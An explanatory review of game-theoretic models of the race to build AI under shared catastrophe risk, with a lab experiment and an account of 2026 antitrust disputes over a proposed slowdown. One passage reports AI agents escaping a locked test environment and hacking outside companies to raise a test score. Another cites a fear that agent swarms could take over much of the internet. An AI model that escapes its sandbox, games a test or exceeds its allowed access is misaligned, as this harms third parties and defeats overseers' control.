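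## Models of the AI race with a shared catastrophe, 2016 to 2026

A lab that builds dangerous AI too quickly might ruin itself and all its competitors, a risk that firms in the older patent-race models don't face. Each lab therefore has a reason to want a slower race, even when it is ahead, but it still gains from finishing first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of this conflict, in which teams race to build the first AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other.

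### Dividing resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its budget into speed, so the industry moves faster and builds more dangerous AGI. Mergers in this model slow the race and make the resulting AGI less dangerous.

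When enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Suppose AGI is worth 60 to the winner if it is safe, but has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100, or −20. If two rivals are going to build AGI anyway, a third firm that stays out expects to lose 50. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose only 40, so it joins, although all three would prefer that nobody raced.

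*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls such conditions the "suicide region". In its model, well-designed legal liability could deter firms from deploying unsafe AI. If firms verify each other's research, the race slows during development but its final stage becomes less stable. RAND modelled a race between states and found that incentives would probably keep favouring acceleration.

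In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they use some of the extra computing power for safety, but more dangerous when there are many.

The number of rivals may matter less than this suggests. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) uses a different model, in which players choose how far to push a dangerous activity. It finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In that model, merging five labs into three would do little good, but merging all of them might do a lot.

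### Keeping pace with safety

Firms in some of these models choose their speed once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to an all-out race. Their model also has a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's capability.

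There is no risk while the best AI is below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing AI stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

Suppose a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year, while a rival's full-speed progress lowers them by 10 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and both firms are exactly at the threshold. Each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent with no risk if both keep pace with safety. Joint restraint lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points, but it benefits both if the hazard rate from racing is above 5 percent a year.

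A firm loses more by slowing down alone, because it gives up half of its 20 percent growth while its rival's progress harms it as much as before. When the rival is certain to race, slowing down benefits the firm only if the hazard rate is above 10 percent.

| Hazard rate while AI is ahead of safety | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race |
| Between 5% and 10% a year | Either race or keep pace with safety |
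| Above 10% a year | Keep pace with safety |

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the fraction of full speed at which safety advances, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The cutoffs apply to the hazard rate itself when that rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. If it rises with distance, they apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

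Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather keep pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms level with each other would each be worth 16 percent more if both kept pace than if both raced. Yet a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would lose about 1.5 percent of its value by slowing down. These firms need an agreement, or at least a shared expectation that both will keep pace, rather than different preferences.

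Firms give up less by holding back when safety progresses faster. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed in the example above, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent. But if AI is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the leading firm may keep racing.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain restraint by each threatening to race if the other does. The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, because a firm that breaks the agreement then races unnoticed for a while and keeps its lead even after its rival responds.

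In the example with half-speed safety, suppose firms discount the future at 15 percent a year and the hazard rate is 6 percent. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, restraint holds only if each firm learns of the other's progress within about 2.1 years. At a hazard rate of 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year. AI moves faster than this example assumes. If the growth, discount and hazard rates were all ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, about two and a half months and five weeks.

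Secrecy makes a difference only in the middle range. Outside it, firms either race regardless of what they can see or have enough reason to restrain themselves anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that, within the middle range, outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could make restraint easier by reporting on unreleased models.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a starker result for two firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm quickly sees when the other stops, one can stop and expect its rival to follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be irrational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

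These findings seem to contradict *Racing to the precipice*, in which better information made the race more dangerous. The results probably differ because a team in a single contest has a reason to cut corners when it learns its rival is close, while firms that can keep adjusting can slow down when they see a rival slow down. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that public information about capabilities is safer than private information except in highly decisive races, where the leader is almost certain to win. For labs considering an agreement, this favours being open about their progress, which they can do without sharing their methods.

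### What makes a lab accept another month

Gan estimated how much time a common rule might add. In the model, three equal labs start level and race to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, puts five percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses.

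If a lab survives, it has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize Π, which Gan sets at three times B. An earlier lab is more likely to win, but being first doesn't guarantee it. A lab's payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B),

where H is the danger added up over the whole period and all three labs, r is the discount rate, T is the lab's arrival date and p is its chance of winning the prize.

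Slowing down helps because safety knowledge grows with time, so people know more about controlling each dangerous stage when it arrives. Let V be the amount by which H falls when every lab arrives a month later. A common rule delays all the labs equally, so it does not change any lab's chance of winning. With each month of delay the labs lose only the discount rate r, 0.25 percent, so they gain from delay as long as V is above r.

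A lab acting alone controls only one of the N laboratories, so its own delay reduces the danger by only V/N. Even if the prize did not depend on speed, the lab would accept the delay only if V/N were above r. V would therefore have to be above Nr, or 0.75 percent a month for three labs. Part of the problem is that the lab does not count the protection its delay gives its rivals.

Competition for the prize raises the required V much further. In Gan's model, a month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent. With B set at 1 and the prize at 3, a lab expects 2 if all arrive together and 2.05 if it is a month ahead, a gain of 2.5 percent. Adding the discount rate brings the gain from arriving a month earlier to 2.75 percent. The lab's own delay brings only a third of V, so it slows down only if V is more than three times that gain, or about 8.3 percent.

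The general formula for this racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). With κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, again about 8.3. Most of the hurry comes from business stealing, as in the older race models.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In Gan's main scenario, V falls as labs slow down, and they keep slowing until V reaches their hurdle. The hurdle is higher in a race, so labs stop slowing sooner and settle on a faster pace.

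| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The racing row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The model itself produces the differences between the racing row and the other rows. All the inputs are illustrative.

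The common rule is also extreme, because it nearly stops capability research and leaves most progress to growth in the number of chips. It maximizes the labs' joint profits, which don't include the harm a catastrophe would do to people or the loss to customers who would wait years longer for better AI.

The number of labs makes a large difference. If Gan removes one of the three, the other two put only 11 percent of their computing power into research and take 27.7 months to finish. With four labs, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent, and they finish in 14.6 months. Each lab keeps its own computing power in this comparison, so the comparison doesn't describe a merger.

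Restraint by a single lab lowers the risk much less than a rule does. If one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. UChicago Harris reports that competitors in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also slow down in response to a credible promise of restraint.

In Gan's model, safety requirements alone do not slow the labs either. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but the labs increase capability research until it uses the remaining 75 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each lab choose its own speed, will not slow the race.

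### When Gan's result fails

Gan repeated the calculation with a much smaller danger, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule still slows development greatly. It puts 0.72 percent of computing power into research, which by Gan's equations then takes about 48 months, and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent.

The role of the prize is less certain. In the main scenario, making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs already counted all the danger they create, the same change would close only 39 percent. Because the effects of the two causes multiply, no single percentage describes the prize's contribution. The average of the two figures is 65 percent in the main scenario and 44 percent at the lower level of danger.

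Some assumptions break the calculation altogether.

| Assumption | What happens |
|---|---|
| At full speed, the period lasts less than about 13 months | No value of κ makes labs settle on a 50% research share |
| The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12% | Labs exceed a 50% share even if speed does not affect the prize |
| A 12-month pause at the start leaves the risk above about 49%, instead of 40% | No value of κ makes labs settle on a 50% research share |
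| Safety knowledge does not grow | Nobody slows down, even under a common rule |

The first three failures concern the assumed speed of the race and don't imply that labs would stop racing. If κ stays at its original value in Gan's model and the period is shortened to 9 months, the labs race even harder and finish in 7, while under a common rule they would take 63.

The last failure is more serious because, if nobody learns how to make AI safer during a delay, the delay only lengthens the time people are exposed to dangerous systems. The case for a slower pace in this model therefore depends on safety research progressing in the meantime.

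The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it, whereas real labs can react to each other's progress, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's work. The model leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race. A long period of restraint might be much more expensive for a lab that needs better AI models to keep its customers.

### Publication as a brake

If every lab published its capability findings completely and immediately, none could get ahead. Gan finds that the labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even without one.

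Publication also changes how each lab weighs the danger. One lab's research now advances every lab, so it brings the common arrival date forward and adds to the common danger in the same proportion. Suppose each of three labs accounts for a third of the shared progress. If one lab does slightly more research, it brings a third of the benefit and a third of the danger that would follow if all three did more. The ratio of benefit to danger is therefore the same for one lab as for all three, and the lab slows down until V equals r, as the industry would under a common rule.

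Gan's labs bear no research cost, unlike the free riders in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. The labs hold back because none of them can win by hurrying and everyone faces the danger.

Gan assumes that the shared frontier advances at the average of the labs' efforts, not the sum, so three labs that publish everything progress no faster than one lab working at the same rate. This amounts to assuming all their work is duplicated. If their findings added up instead, the labs could move much faster but would have no more reason to, so they would still choose the 69-month pace and each could do less research.

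The result depends on labs publishing all their research immediately. If a lab can delay publication, it has a head start for that long and part of the race returns. The same happens if it keeps some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which could read what domestic labs published.

Labs or governments could also trade knowledge for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side loses something by breaking it. When the rewards for leading are high, however, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far the laggard is behind.

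### Putting three labs' computing power together

Gan does not examine a merged project, but one of the model's equations can show how fast one might go. With Gan's numbers, the time T in months satisfies

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x),

where x is the amount of computing power in capability research, measured against everything one lab owns. A single lab that uses half of its computing power has x = 0.5, which gives 18 months. If three equal labs merge and keep half of their combined computing power in capability research, x is 1.5. The right side becomes 2.06 and T is about 12.5 months.

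Tripling the computing power saves less than a third of the time because returns diminish and the merged project has less time to add chips.

| Share of pooled computing power in capability research | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 months |
| 25% | 15.8 months |
| 16.7% | 18 months |
| 10% | 21 months |
| 5% | 25.4 months |

The merged project would be slower than the race only if it put less than about 17 percent of its computing power into capability research. At about 17 percent, it would use as much computing power for this research as one of the three labs did before the merger. It could therefore cut the industry's total capability research by two-thirds and still finish when the separate labs would have.

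This calculation counts only computing power. The project might go faster than the table suggests if it combined the labs' secret methods, or slower if shared management delayed its decisions. The calculation also assumes that the extra chips do new research. If the project used them to repeat experiments, as separate labs often do, it would save much less time.

In Gan's model, a merged project that finished quickly would be more dangerous, because safety knowledge depends on time and on the share of computing power given to safety, not on total computing power. By Gan's equations, finishing in 12.5 months would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 85 percent.

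But if the merger included every competitor, the owners would have little reason to go that fast. They would face the common rule's hurdle of 0.25 percent a month instead of 8.3 percent, so they would again choose the 69-month pace and use only about 0.02 percent of their computing power for capability research. A strong rival outside the project would give them a reason to hurry, and together they could go faster than any of them could alone.

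### A race in the laboratory

All these results assume that labs calculate their interests carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each further round it had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

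A winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safely would each earn 59 points. Two who always chose unsafely would each earn 68 before any setback. Allowing for the risk of a setback, they would average about 61 points each when the maximum was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent.

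| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

These figures cover 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. People took the unsafe option more than half the time, even when mutual safety would have earned them about eight times as much. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent would lead people to choose the safe option more often, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

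They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other's choices. In one estimate, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made an unsafe choice.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice in the fullest estimate, a result that was only just statistically significant. But after a player's own unsafe choice, the same estimate found that players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these tests in advance, and they caution that the associations do not establish cause.

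The experiment also left out the shared catastrophe. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players did not have to fear a rival's recklessness and could not protect a rival by slowing down. The experiment best supports the behavior that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model rely on, in which each side watches the other and responds in kind.

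## Agreements among AI labs and antitrust law in 2026

In September 2026, the head of one leading AI lab publicly proposed that the industry slow down, and the heads of three others agreed within a day. Such replies could make restraint easier to sustain, but US antitrust law may prohibit competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

### From an open letter to a lawsuit

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training.

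A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The employees wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

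Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and called for an immediate slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a global agreement. Training would continue under this plan, but more slowly.

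Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes both. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that day, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier. President Trump rejected it as a gift to China.

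On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow improvements to competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

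The complaint does not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. An agreement may be harder to prove, because companies can share the opinion that AI should slow down without promising to slow it. The firm promise in Altman's first reply concerned evaluators. Lehane's remark is more damaging because it shows that the labs were cooperating, though perhaps on safety methods rather than speed.

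Damages would also be hard to calculate. The alleged harm is to paid subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If a slowdown made a year's subscription worth $20 less to each of 10 million people, they would lose $200 million and could claim three times as much. But the court would first have to estimate how good the AI models would have been without the slowdown.

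### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone, so OpenAI's unilateral pause in July raised no problem under it. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal without this weighing.

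| What the labs do | Likely treatment | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a dangerous flaw | Usually lawful | Exchanging prices, release dates or product plans |
| Run a joint safety research project | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Restricting members' separate research |
| Adopt a common safety test | Rule of reason, depends on the test | Designing the test to exclude a competitor |
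| Agree on a release date or a limit on capability research | Probably unlawful without legal authority from the government | Secrecy, or no link to a specific danger |

*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American competition specialists feared a collective slowdown would belong in the last row. There is little direct precedent, partly because the American carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls settled before trial. But a 1978 Supreme Court decision makes a slowdown hard to defend. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, not whether competition is good. A lab that justified a slowdown as protection against catastrophe would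 make a similar argument.

Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow research because, as the race models showed, firms can raise their profits by agreeing to do less of it, even if nobody is in danger. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common rule appeals to people worried about a catastrophe because no lab loses its place by waiting, but a cartel offers its members the same assurance.

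The labs could reply that safety is part of a product's quality, but this defends a common safety test better than a common release schedule. Suppose one lab needs four weeks to pass a safety test and another needs ten. If each can release its model as soon as it passes, the first releases six weeks earlier, and both have a reason to get better at safety. If they agree to release together after ten weeks, they no longer have that reason.

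### The existing legal routes

The lawyer Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Labs could register a shared safety laboratory under the 1984 Act to limit damages in private antitrust suits, but registration would give little protection to an agreement to slow AI development.

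Labs could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues similar advisory opinions. But a favourable letter doesn't stop consumers from suing, and the department reviews only plans not yet carried out. For labs that had already been working together for several weeks, a letter could cover only their future plans.

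Labs get the most protection from antitrust law by acting through government. Competitors may lobby together for a law that slows them all, and if Congress passes one, obeying it is not a private agreement. Informal approval from officials is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that officials' tacit approval would not have made the scheme legal. The Defense Production Act lets the president formally organise voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow the rules a defence against antitrust suits. But a president who had rejected pacing would have to start the process.

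AI labs have little general guidance on how antitrust law applies to agreements among them. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2014, the two agencies stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement helps labs that want to warn each other about hacking, but it doesn't cover agreements on the pace of AI development.

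### Does shared safety research speed up AI?

Labs have shared safety research for years with little legal trouble. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI from human judgements. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with a person choosing the better of two short clips about 900 times. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models.

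Hiring gives labs a reason to share, as it did before 2020. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once a lab publishes them. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

Some of this research clearly advances capabilities too. The 2017 method was meant to help people get what they want from a machine when they can't write down a precise goal, but it also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method also helped produce ChatGPT, which intensified the race.

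A test for dangerous behaviour does less to improve a model's capabilities, but it can still bring a release forward. Suppose a lab will not release a model until it has fixed the model's tendency to hack, which would take the lab six months on its own. If a rival's published method cuts this to two months, customers get the model four months sooner. Sharing such work can therefore make AI safer and speed up its release.

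### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

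The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI, and in Gan's model, safety requirements alone did not slow the race. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord leaves room for later laws, but it does not exempt the companies' meetings from antitrust law.

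Outside evaluators may affect the pace of AI development more than the accord's other terms. Anthropic began working with them in the autumn, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in November. The evaluators' reports could make restraint easier, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Rivals that learn of each other's progress from these reports also need not exchange product plans, which would be legally riskier.

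### Who should get an exemption?

Some lawyers and politicians already wanted to protect cooperation on security before the September essay appeared. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate work on AI security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued. A narrow exemption makes sense if fear of triple damages would otherwise keep a lab from telling rivals about a flaw that their models share.

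The companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

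Whether a slowdown would protect the leading labs from competition, as critics charge, depends on which labs it binds. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by only about three to ten months, so if only the leaders slowed down, they could soon lose their advantage. They would be better protected if the limit also bound the labs behind them, or if complying cost more than a small lab could afford. The greatest danger to competition would come from an antitrust exemption that let the leaders write rules for everyone.

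In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about cooperation among AI labs. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One believed that courts could handle legitimate cooperation under the rule of reason and asked the antitrust agencies for prompt review letters. That expert also warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down a plastic competitor. Another expert worried about a slippery slope and wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

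The most important disagreement was about the 1978 engineers' case. One expert argued that it may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, guidance could reassure labs that share findings or adopt a common test, but only an act of Congress could make a bare agreement to slow down lawful.

Some critics would rather have the government set the pace. One of the Chamber's experts wanted regulation in advance because the major developers had shown that safety did not drive their decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry cannot restrain itself, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

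### A speed limit in law

Amodei moved closer to that position on November 30, when he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because labs would be obeying a law, they would not need a private agreement on speed.

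Such a wait slows AI development more when development is already fast. If a lab takes a year to build each generation, adding 60 to 90 days lowers the pace by about 14 to 20 percent. If AI has cut that time to 90 days, the same wait lowers the pace by 40 to 50 percent. The rule would therefore have the most effect when AI was doing the most to speed up its own development. The effect would be smaller if labs could do other useful work while they waited.

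By December the plan had critics on both sides. Axios reported that Sacks had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would bend the rules to their own advantage. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objected that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, changing American antitrust law would not be enough, because Chinese labs would also have to slow down.
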